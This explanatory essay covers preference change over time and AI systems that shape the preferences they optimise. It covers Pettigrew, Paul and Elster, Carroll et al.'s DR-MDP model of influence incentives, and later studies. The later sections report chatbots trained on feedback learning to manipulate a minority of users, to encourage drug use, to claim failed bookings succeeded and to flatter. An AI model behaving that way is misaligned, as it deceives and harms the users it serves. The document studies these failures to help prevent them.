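Pettigrew lets every self have a say about everything. He treats a person as a group whose members are his past, present and possible future selves, and averages their utilities, giving some selves more weight than others. The probabilities come from the present self alone, who normally has the best information. For a choice without uncertainty,

U(option) = w₁ × past rating + w₂ × present rating + w₃ × future rating

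where the weights add up to 1. Let option A be the job abroad and option B staying near Mara. The past self is Jonas in the months after his father's funeral, when she came every evening. The future self is Jonas after ten years abroad. The present Jonas has no preference either way, which this model has to represent as a tie.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: job abroad | 2 | 6 | 9 |
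| B: staying | 8 | 6 | 3 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on Jonas's past, present and future selves, the job scores 0.4 + 3 + 2.7 = 6.1 and staying scores 1.6 + 3 + 0.9 = 5.5, so he should go. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the job scores 0.8 + 3 + 0.9 = 4.7 and staying scores 3.2 + 3 + 0.3 = 6.5, so he should stay. Only the weights differ between the two calculations; the facts about Jonas, Mara and the job are the same. Since the present ratings cancel out, the job's score minus the score for staying is 6 × (w₃ − w₁), and Jonas should go exactly when his future self has more weight than his past self.

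The result also depends on all three selves using the same scale. A utility function has no natural unit, so the older Jonas may give a 9 where the younger one would have given a 4.5 for an equally strong feeling. If we halve the future ratings and keep the first set of weights, the job scores 4.75 and staying scores 5.05, which reverses the advice. Isaacs objects to Pettigrew's method partly because standard utilities give no basis for such comparisons. Bykvist, who also needs these comparisons, replies that we make them all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

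A past rating may also reflect beliefs that Jonas has since given up. Suppose he gave the job a 2 because he thought he was as likely to be lonely abroad (which he rated 0) as to make friends there (which he rated 4). He now puts the chance of making friends at 90%. If he combines his past ratings of the two outcomes with today's probabilities, the job's rating rises from 2 to 3.6. Pettigrew acknowledges that his method can give different advice depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes, though he thinks he can solve the problem. In this example the finer description seems better, because it keeps Jonas's past values while correcting his mistaken estimate of the odds.

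### What could justify the weights?

Pettigrew doubts that rationality alone can determine how much weight each self should get, but offers considerations that a person may reasonably use to decide. These considerations develop Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected.

Earlier selves sometimes make sacrifices that benefit later ones. In Pettigrew's example, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. Pettigrew thinks Roshni may let this tip a close decision even though her grandmother is dead. He compares her with Blandine, who spent years practising music to become a performer but recently lost all interest in it. That work also earned her a place to study physics. Pettigrew argues that Blandine owes her past selves something, as Roshni owes her grandmother. If Jonas once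 turned down a promotion to stay near Mara, and the friendship he enjoys today is partly the result, his earlier self has a similar claim.

Many philosophers find this strange. Richard Brandt thought it odd to decide what to do for oneself partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Another objection is that Blandine gave up her earlier wish, whereas Roshni's grandmother never gave up hers. Pettigrew answers that none of Blandine's past selves gave it up, since each kept her values for as long as she existed. This answer depends on treating selves as separate parties much more than most people do. A debt to one's past self is also hard to distinguish from the sunk-cost effect.

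Shared memories and beliefs are another kind of connection between earlier and later selves. They usually weaken with time, which would justify giving less weight to a self thirty years away than to one next year. Shared values are a third kind, and Pettigrew appeals to alienation to explain why they matter. If all selves had equal weight, a student who despises money could be required to train for business because he will be greedy at forty, and he would hardly recognise the decision as his own.

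Weighting by shared values has an awkward result for love, though. The more a relationship would change someone, the less say the changed self gets in whether to begin it. A solitary man who would become a devoted husband would have to give the husband's preferences less weight because his devotion is a value the solitary man doesn't yet share. Rorty's Louis, who learned from Ella what to love in her, might never have begun their relationship.

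None of these considerations yields an exact number. Pettigrew's sum helps Jonas see that his decision depends on whether he owes more to the man Mara comforted or to the man he will become, but it doesn't settle that question.

### Choices that create the self who judges them

The table for Jonas's choice has one future self, who has spent ten years abroad. If Jonas stays, he will instead become a sixty-year-old with ten more years of Sundays behind him, who may rate staying at 9. Pettigrew accounts for this by giving each possible course of events its own future selves, so the future rating of each option comes from the self who would exist if Jonas chose it. With the first set of weights, which had favoured the job, the job still scores 6.1, but staying now scores 1.6 + 3 + 2.7 = 7.3.

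Being glad afterwards is therefore weak evidence of having chosen well. In Pettigrew's most troubling case, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk, but she will have a different child. If she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. That love would be real, but it would still be a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh, by contrast, would regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

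L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a related worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew agrees with Paul and Sunstein that this test often fails when the nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, because people may approve only as a result of that change.

Friendship has the same structure in a milder form. Before Jonas met Mara, he would not have missed her. If he had become close to someone else instead, he would probably be just as glad of that friendship. His gratitude for Mara is a good reason to keep her as a friend, but it doesn't show that at thirty he had more reason to befriend her than to befriend anyone else.

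### What a better-informed self would want

Perhaps an improved version of the person, who knows all the relevant facts and reasons well, should decide instead of the earlier or later self. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example. Someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, he wants box B.

Yudkowsky extended this into coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but we can ask the same question about a single person at different ages.

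Asking what each self would want with full information works well for derived preferences, as the diamond shows. For fundamental ones, Bykvist doubts that the selves would agree even with perfect information, because what a fully informed person wants still depends on his character, which has changed. Knowledge does settle some cases. A bachelor who learns that he wouldn't enjoy marriage may lose interest in it if he wanted it only on condition that he would enjoy it. If he believes that marriage is sacred, learning this won't change his preference. A theorist could make all the informed selves agree by defining them as caring only about what is objectively valuable, but Bykvist points out that their preferences would then play no part in settling the conflict.

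David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could properly appreciate all the lives a person might lead. For instance, part of the experience of a sheltered religious life comes from not knowing about the alternatives.

Jonas's informed self would know some useful things, such as whether he would be lonely abroad and how badly Mara would take his leaving. But to judge every possible friendship fairly, he would have to know hundreds of potential friends as well as he knows her. If Bagley is right that Jonas's standards grew out of his years with Mara, someone who had lived through all those friendships would have different standards, and it is hard to see why this stranger should decide whether Jonas stays. Yudkowsky's caution about conflicting wishes is sensible, but it leaves the method without an answer in the hardest cases.

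### Choosing and working towards values one doesn't have

Both Pettigrew's sum and Bykvist's comparison require a person to know how his future selves will rate their lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argued that people can't know this when making some of their most important choices. Becoming a parent teaches people what being a parent is like, and it may also change what they care about most. A childless woman can't learn what that life is like any other way, so she can't assign it a utility. In Paul's view, statistics about other parents are too coarse to help enough, and deferring to them would make the choice less her own. Paul proposes that the woman ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become in it.

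Pettigrew replies that uncertainty about a utility is like any other uncertainty. If 40% of parents who resemble a prospective mother rate parenthood at 2 and 60% rate it at 4, its expected utility for her is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Some evidence also suggests that transformative choices aren't special in the way Paul thinks. Mathony and Messerli found that people forecast their own happiness no worse for transformative experiences than for others. That is only partly reassuring, since people misjudge ordinary experiences too, and Paul has more than happiness in mind.

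Paul's argument does seem strong for love. A woman deciding whether to become romantically involved with an acquaintance can read that most couples like them are happy, but she won't learn from this what it would be like to love him. Paul would have her ask whether she wants to find out, which is close to what people in her position actually ask.

Agnes Callard thinks this debate puts too much weight on a single moment of choice. In *Aspiration* (2018) she describes people who work towards a value over years. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something in it that she can't yet hear. She can't fully state her reason for listening, because she would need to have the value already to understand that reason. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate an understanding of the value that the person doesn't yet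 have. The later self has authority here because the earlier self was trying to become her and saw her own taste as defective.

A man moves in with his partner and hopes to come to love her daughter. At first he helps with the girl's homework for her mother's sake. He knows this is the wrong reason, or at least not the best one, and he keeps helping partly to acquire a better one. If he succeeds, it would be perverse to call his later love an imposition on his earlier self. Callard's account explains this better than a weighted sum does, because the earlier and later selves aren't rivals.

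But her account covers fewer cases than the others. Hardly anyone works towards falling out of love, so her account can't settle whether Jonas's indifference after ten years abroad would have any authority. And a recruit to a cult may work just as sincerely towards values he can't yet appreciate, so effort and humility don't guarantee that there is something worth learning to value.

### Sour grapes

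People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The adjustment happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately training oneself to want only what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. Elster concluded that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well a society treats its members, since people might be satisfied only because they have stopped hoping for more.

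A well-known real case of this problem comes from Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000), which describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. Nussbaum concludes that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people want. She proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and the ability to form attachments.

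In 2009 Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences, pointing out that many are rational because people sensibly learn to want things within their reach. He thinks we should separate good ones from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. This respects people more than an external list does. But the village women might have endorsed their modest wishes before the programme came, and the test would then have missed what was wrong with their situation.

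Getting over someone is a case of adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Suppose Jonas loved a woman who married somebody else, and a year later he no longer wanted to be with her. If he had persuaded himself that she had always been dull, he was like the fox, and his new preference rested on a falsehood. If he still saw why he had loved her and was glad to be over her, Bruckner's test gives the right result, and his younger self's misery should not count against his new preference.

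However, the test is only as reliable as the person's reflection. Jonas can look back critically on his old love because whatever ended it left the rest of his judgement intact. If the same influence had also changed what he counts as a good reason, he would endorse the change just as sincerely.

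## What happens when an AI optimises preferences it can influence?

The assistant that got Jonas used to phone calls earned more reward by changing what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of cases like this, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change, including in response to the AI's actions.

### States of the world and states of mind

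A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether Mara is free on Sunday
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, with θ standing for any one of them
- A, the actions open to the AI, such as suggesting a walk or a call
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and state of mind θ to world state s′ and state of mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step, with a separate function for each θ

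A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person scores a step, so it covers beliefs, moods and hunger as well as tastes. If Jonas prefers calls only because he wrongly thinks Mara is tired of walking, that also counts as a change in θ in the model.

Each step in an ordinary Markov decision process has one score, but in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) the same step can have different scores as a person's preferences change. Jonas might give a Sunday phone call 2 when he loves walks, and 8 once he has got used to calls. A designer has to decide which preferences to score by before an AI can maximise anything.

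Whether an AI has influenced someone depends on how they would have changed without it. The model therefore includes an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. An AI influences a person if the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for that objective influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so an influence incentive can exist even if the system has no representation of the person's preferences.

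### Why adding up satisfaction favours influence

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
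| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

With real-time reward, the designer lets Bob score each step according to his state of mind at that step. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

If the AI does nothing for H steps, it gets 10H in total. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it gets −100 on the first step and +100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Inaction therefore scores higher over two steps (20 versus 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100).

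The paper proves a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the change between them is irreversible and nothing happens by chance. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without it, and the AI plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy brings the change about. This is because the reward it gives up to change the person is fixed, while the extra reward accumulates with each later step.

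A defender of real-time reward could say the AI is right to convert Bob, because one bad step leads to many very good ones. But this assumes that a score of 100 from the converted Bob means ten times as much as a 10 from the original Bob, and, as with Pettigrew's weighted sum, much can depend on such comparisons. The original Bob could try to protect himself by giving conversion an even lower score. The converted Bob could then raise his scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

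Maximising real-time reward can even override a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, constant inaction yields 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced self scores both options higher. This is a stronger objection than Bob's case because it doesn't require us to decide which self is right.

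### Letting the first self judge everything

A designer who distrusts the later selves could use the person's initial scores for every step. Engineers do something like this if they learn what a person wants now and train a system to maximise it over a long future. Using the initial scores works well for the original Bob, who gives every conspiracy theory −100, so the AI never shows him any.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his preferences, however, the AI's best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his old views, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning a new reward model every year might not free him, because each time he would say he wanted more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the start might encourage unhealthy habits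 of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

Using only the initial scores doesn't stop the AI from changing the person either. The initial scores of Derek, the would-be poet adapted from Parfit's story, favour poetry, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps him writing, even though he comes to hate it and gives each further step −10.

### Would a shorter planning horizon help?

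An AI's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Bob is safe from a system that plans two steps ahead but not from one that plans three, so a short horizon would protect him, but Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon's length has three different effects.

A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or slowly changing their politics. It also leaves less time for influence to make up for its initial losses, which is what protects Bob. But it can also make a system ignore the long-term harms of influence. A system that considers only the next step will choose a misleading headline because it gets more engagement today, even though it makes readers distrust the recommendations tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead will choose real news. YouTube explored longer horizons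 partly to avoid clickbait.

These effects can combine so that influence is worthwhile only for horizons of medium length. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Since different kinds of influence are worthwhile at different horizons, a designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

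Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, and its developers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions. Although the recommender chooses only one video at a time, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session if its predictions are accurate enough.

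### The same numbers and the opposite verdict

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self wants it to always show them.

The paper compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or leave her alone. When tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and would want the AI to nudge her even when she was tired.

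Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions have the same effects in both cases. Yet many people who would object to the AI converting Bob would be happy for it to nudge Diana. An objective that uses only the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so if these people are right about both, it gets at least one case wrong.

A critic could answer that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Including these facts in the objective could distinguish the cases. But someone would have to decide which facts make an influence acceptable, and more data about Bob's and Diana's preferences wouldn't settle that.

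### Why adding the state of mind to the inputs is not enough

We could make θ part of the state, like the number for Jonas's attachment to Mara, and use one reward function for everything. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function can express any utility function over whole courses of events that a designer chooses, provided the state includes the full history.

So a fixed function exists, but that doesn't tell us which one an AI should optimise. Bob begins the conversion step with his original state of mind and ends it with the new one. A function can take both as inputs, but someone still has to decide which of them scores the step. If we score each step by Bob's state of mind at the time, we are back to real-time reward. A function that always uses the original Bob's scores is just as fixed, and so is one that always uses the converted Bob's, but optimising these two functions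 leads to opposite actions even though they take the same inputs.

The model of Jonas's attachment has the same problem. An afternoon with Mara scored 1 + 2k, so an assistant could raise the total by making him more attached to her. If the function had a similar term for his attachment to the assistant, which is always available on Sundays, the assistant could increase that attachment instead.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

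Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score a person in state of mind θ would give step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. θ₀ is the initial state of mind, θₜ the one at step t, and θ_H the final one. Except in the last row, the AI maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Favours turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
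| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Favours any influence that makes the final self approve |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | If later changes don't count, the AI should have no reason to cause them | Lock-in, or a miserable later self |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ of the average of R(t; θ), over the states of mind the person would have had at step t under inaction | People should be free to develop as they would have without the AI | Doesn't aim to improve on that development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
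| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops exactly as under inaction | Rules out influence completely | Forbids good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still favours influence that works at once, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
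| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ_P), for one chosen state of mind θ_P | One state of mind is the right judge | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | For every reachable θ, expected Σ R(t; θ) is at least as high as under inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and no worse for the rest | No possible self should be worse off than without the AI | Often leaves only inaction |

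Developers rarely choose one of these objectives deliberately, but their methods often resemble one. If users rate every reply from a chatbot and its developers maximise the total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time reward. If users give only one rating at the end, it is closer to final reward. Standard RLHF also resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them and an answer can affect how they judge it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward.

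In Bob's case, final reward is even worse than real-time reward, because it favours converting him even when the AI plans only one step ahead. The converted Bob would rate the conversion at 100, whereas the original Bob would rate inaction at only 10.

### A veto for every possible self

The paper proposes two of the objectives in the table, ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward. ParetoUD allows influence only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the whole policy at least as highly as inaction. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, and the Pareto condition requires the AI to take any improvement that the person would not object to in any of those states.

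The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule doesn't favour either one, so the AI may break the tie arbitrarily. It also ignores Taylor's wish to decide without help, unless the scores reflect that wish.

For Bob, the rule forbids all influence. His original self assigns inaction a total value of 30 over three steps. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories once, the total drops to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes it. He would welcome this veto, but Diana's tired self can block every nudge in the same way. ParetoUD leads to inaction in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues use to compare all the objectives.

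The rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the AI behaved badly. Suppose the AI could recommend a book on checking sources that the original Bob would love, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate. The rule forbids the recommendation because the conspiracy theorist's preferences count, even if the AI would never create him. A better rule might ignore selves that only manipulation could produce, but it would have to define manipulation, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that judgement.

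The paper concludes that designers must either accept a level of caution that may rule out useful help or make disputable judgements about which influence is acceptable. It is still mildly optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### How much can such a simple model show?

Bob, Derek and Diana are toy examples with invented numbers. They refute the claim that optimising initial preferences, or planning only one step ahead, always prevents harmful influence, but they can't show how often an objective would fail in practice. In the model, the AI also knows all the person's reward functions and how they change. This is unrealistic, but it strengthens the negative conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge.

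The need for an inaction baseline is a more serious weakness. A recommender has to show something, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. For Jonas, the baseline could be planning his own Sundays or using another company's assistant. The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on the choice of baseline. *Constructive Alignment*, which proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, also needs a baseline and suggests that in education it might be a human tutor.

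The model also has no explicit place for preferences about one's own preferences. Its reward functions score the AI's actions and what happens in the world, but not changes from one state of mind to another. Jonas dreads the day when he no longer misses Mara, but he could express this only indirectly, by giving a low score to any action that might lead there. This matters because people who object to manipulation often object to how someone's mind changed, not only to what that person ended up wanting. The paper suggests letting reward functions score such changes directly. Jonas could then express his dread, but if his views about which changes are acceptable can themselves change, we would again have to decide which of them to use.

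### Experiments with simulated users

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested these incentives on simulated users. The users' tastes gradually shifted towards whatever they expected to be able to enjoy. Users with some tastes chose more predictably than others, which made them easier to satisfy.

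The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the next step with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also scored the recommended items in two other ways, by the users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained a long-term recommender on all three scores to penalise it for shifting users' tastes.

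| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that were easy to serve, and it served their original tastes worst. As expected, the penalised version did well on the scores it had been trained on. The more informative result is that it got about 30% less engagement than the long-term system.

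Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict how users' tastes would change, using only records of what users had seen and chosen. Its estimates were sometimes well off, but it ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-term recommenders correctly. A company could therefore try to estimate these effects before releasing a recommender. The researchers designed the setting so that shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, so the study shows how the incentive works but not how common it is.

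In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as chatbots, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that other language models generated for simulated users. In one scenario, users were tempted by drugs or violence and liked being told to go ahead, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

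When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. These tests average over many kinds of user, so they can easily miss behaviour directed at a few.

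The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

Most of this influence is on beliefs or ratings, not on lasting preferences. The users in the drug scenario already wanted encouragement, and the travellers came to believe something false. In one scenario, the chatbot could persuade undecided users to do something harmful, which could make them rate it more highly afterwards, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also got useful results only for conversations of one or two turns, because training over longer ones was unstable. They report that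 Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real people. In that study, RLHF made language models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers were right.

### What real people reward

Even a slight bias in human ratings can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how raters' bias enters the reward model and then grows during optimisation. It points out that earlier evidence was mostly observational and couldn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method.

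Training can amplify a slight bias in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a model that originally gave each answer half the time would give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

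*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a reward model can absorb bias from the rater's state at the time of rating. In DR-MDP terms, the scores come from the θ the rater had at that moment.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on feedback from real users. A reward model predicted when users would react to a message with a heart. This reward was combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and given no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high one. Since only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, even the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

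The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When optimised too much, it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Han and colleagues found that a system can learn to attract approval from real people, but they didn't test whether those people's preferences had changed.

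Experiments on sycophancy come closer to testing this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study with human participants, sycophantic responses raised people's belief that they had been in the right in a conflict by 1.08 points on the rating scale. Their willingness to repair the conflict fell by 0.53 points, and their likelihood of returning to the AI rose by 0.51. Sycophancy therefore changed what people intended to do and made them want more of it. If developers rewarded a system for return visits, training would tend to make it more sycophantic. An assistant trained this way could make Jonas less inclined to apologise to Mara after a quarrel, and he might like the assistant more as a result.

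This effect could still be a change in belief rather than taste, since Jonas might have become convinced that Mara was to blame. The fall in satisfaction with other people that Ibrahim and colleagues found is harder to explain this way. They compared the sycophantic AI with a neutral one that had the same tone and style, so affirmation probably caused the difference, rather than friendliness.

More flattery doesn't always make people more satisfied with an AI. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an AI's default behaviour an average satisfaction rating of 4.41, compared with 3.76 for a version designed to be objective. Two deliberately sycophantic versions also had lower average satisfaction than the default. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, but that figure combines all the versions, so it doesn't show that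 sycophancy caused the changes.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that participants trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited, while uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. These are correlations, but they suggest that people penalise flattery when they notice it. Training on their approval would then favour flattery they don't notice, which they are least able to guard against.

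The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and academic researchers. It used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

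In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and some may like handing decisions over. On artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

Some of the riskiest conversations concerned personal relationships. Users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or someone they were pursuing, and appeared to send its messages word for word, sometimes over a hundred exchanges. Sharma and colleagues found that some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Training on a thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would have rewarded the draft without accounting for the later regret.

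## How do learning methods track preferences that shift over time?

An assistant that learned Jonas's tastes this spring will serve him worse each year unless it keeps learning. Engineers can keep a model up to date in several ways, each of which relies on a guess about how quickly preferences change. All of these methods track changes in preferences regardless of cause, including changes the assistant itself caused.

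### Retraining on recent data

The simplest method is to collect new comparisons periodically and retrain the model. Developers may use a sliding window, discarding comparisons older than a cut-off. This works if preferences stay roughly the same within the window and until the next round of training. If Jonas's knees give out a week after a yearly update, the assistant will keep suggesting long walks for 51 weeks.

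Continual updating shortens the delay, but *ARF-RLHF* (2025) warns that it may make the scorer unstable. The paper tested its continual method by introducing biased feedback on a different dataset every 500 training steps. The scores followed each shift, but a deliberate push in one direction is easier to follow than one person's wavering preferences.

Recent data can also mislead. People usually rate an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that these ratings miss later changes of opinion. Frequent retraining on them would then keep a model up to date only with first impressions. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a model trained on one session of a person's moral judgements may fail to predict that person's later decisions. A model that always uses the latest answer also treats a careless reply the same as a change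 of mind.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Developers can also keep the old comparisons but give them less weight. Suppose Jonas has compared a long answer with a short one 100 times. In the first 60 comparisons, he chose the long answer 80% of the time. Then his eyesight got worse, and in the last 40 he chose the short answer 80% of the time.

Suppose a man chose the long answer in 80% of his earlier comparisons but only 20% of his recent ones, and the earlier comparisons make up 60% of the data. If every comparison counts equally, long answers win 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the long answer then scores higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. A system trained on these scores would write him long answers, even though he now usually wants short ones.

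Now suppose the newest comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.97, the one before that 0.97², and so on. The older 60 comparisons have only 26% of the total weight, so the estimated share for long answers falls to 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20%, or about 36%. The model now favours short answers, although it still overestimates how often Jonas wants long ones.

This improvement makes the estimate noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer choices. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally noisy estimate:

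effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 31.7² / 16.9, or about 60. The table shows what happens with other weights. The random error is one standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Weight of each comparison | Estimated share for long answers (now really 20%) | Effective sample | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 56% | 100 | 4 |
| 0.97 to the power of its age | 36% | 60 | 5 |
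| 0.9 to the power of its age | 21% | 19 | 9 |
| 0.5 to the power of its age | 20% | 3 | 23 |
| Newest 40 only | 20% | 40 | 6 |

A weight of 0.5 removes the influence of Jonas's old taste but bases the estimate on about three choices, so a few careless ones could reverse it. If his preferences had never changed, the estimates in every row would be right on average, and discounting would only add noise. The best estimate comes from using only the newest 40 comparisons, but a developer would have to know when his eyesight got worse to choose that cutoff.

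Discounting also takes time to respond. After a long steady period and a sudden reversal like this one, the model's prediction changes only when the new comparisons hold half the total weight. That takes 23 comparisons with a weight of 0.97 and 7 with a weight of 0.9. If Jonas reveals the preference once a week, 23 comparisons take more than five months.

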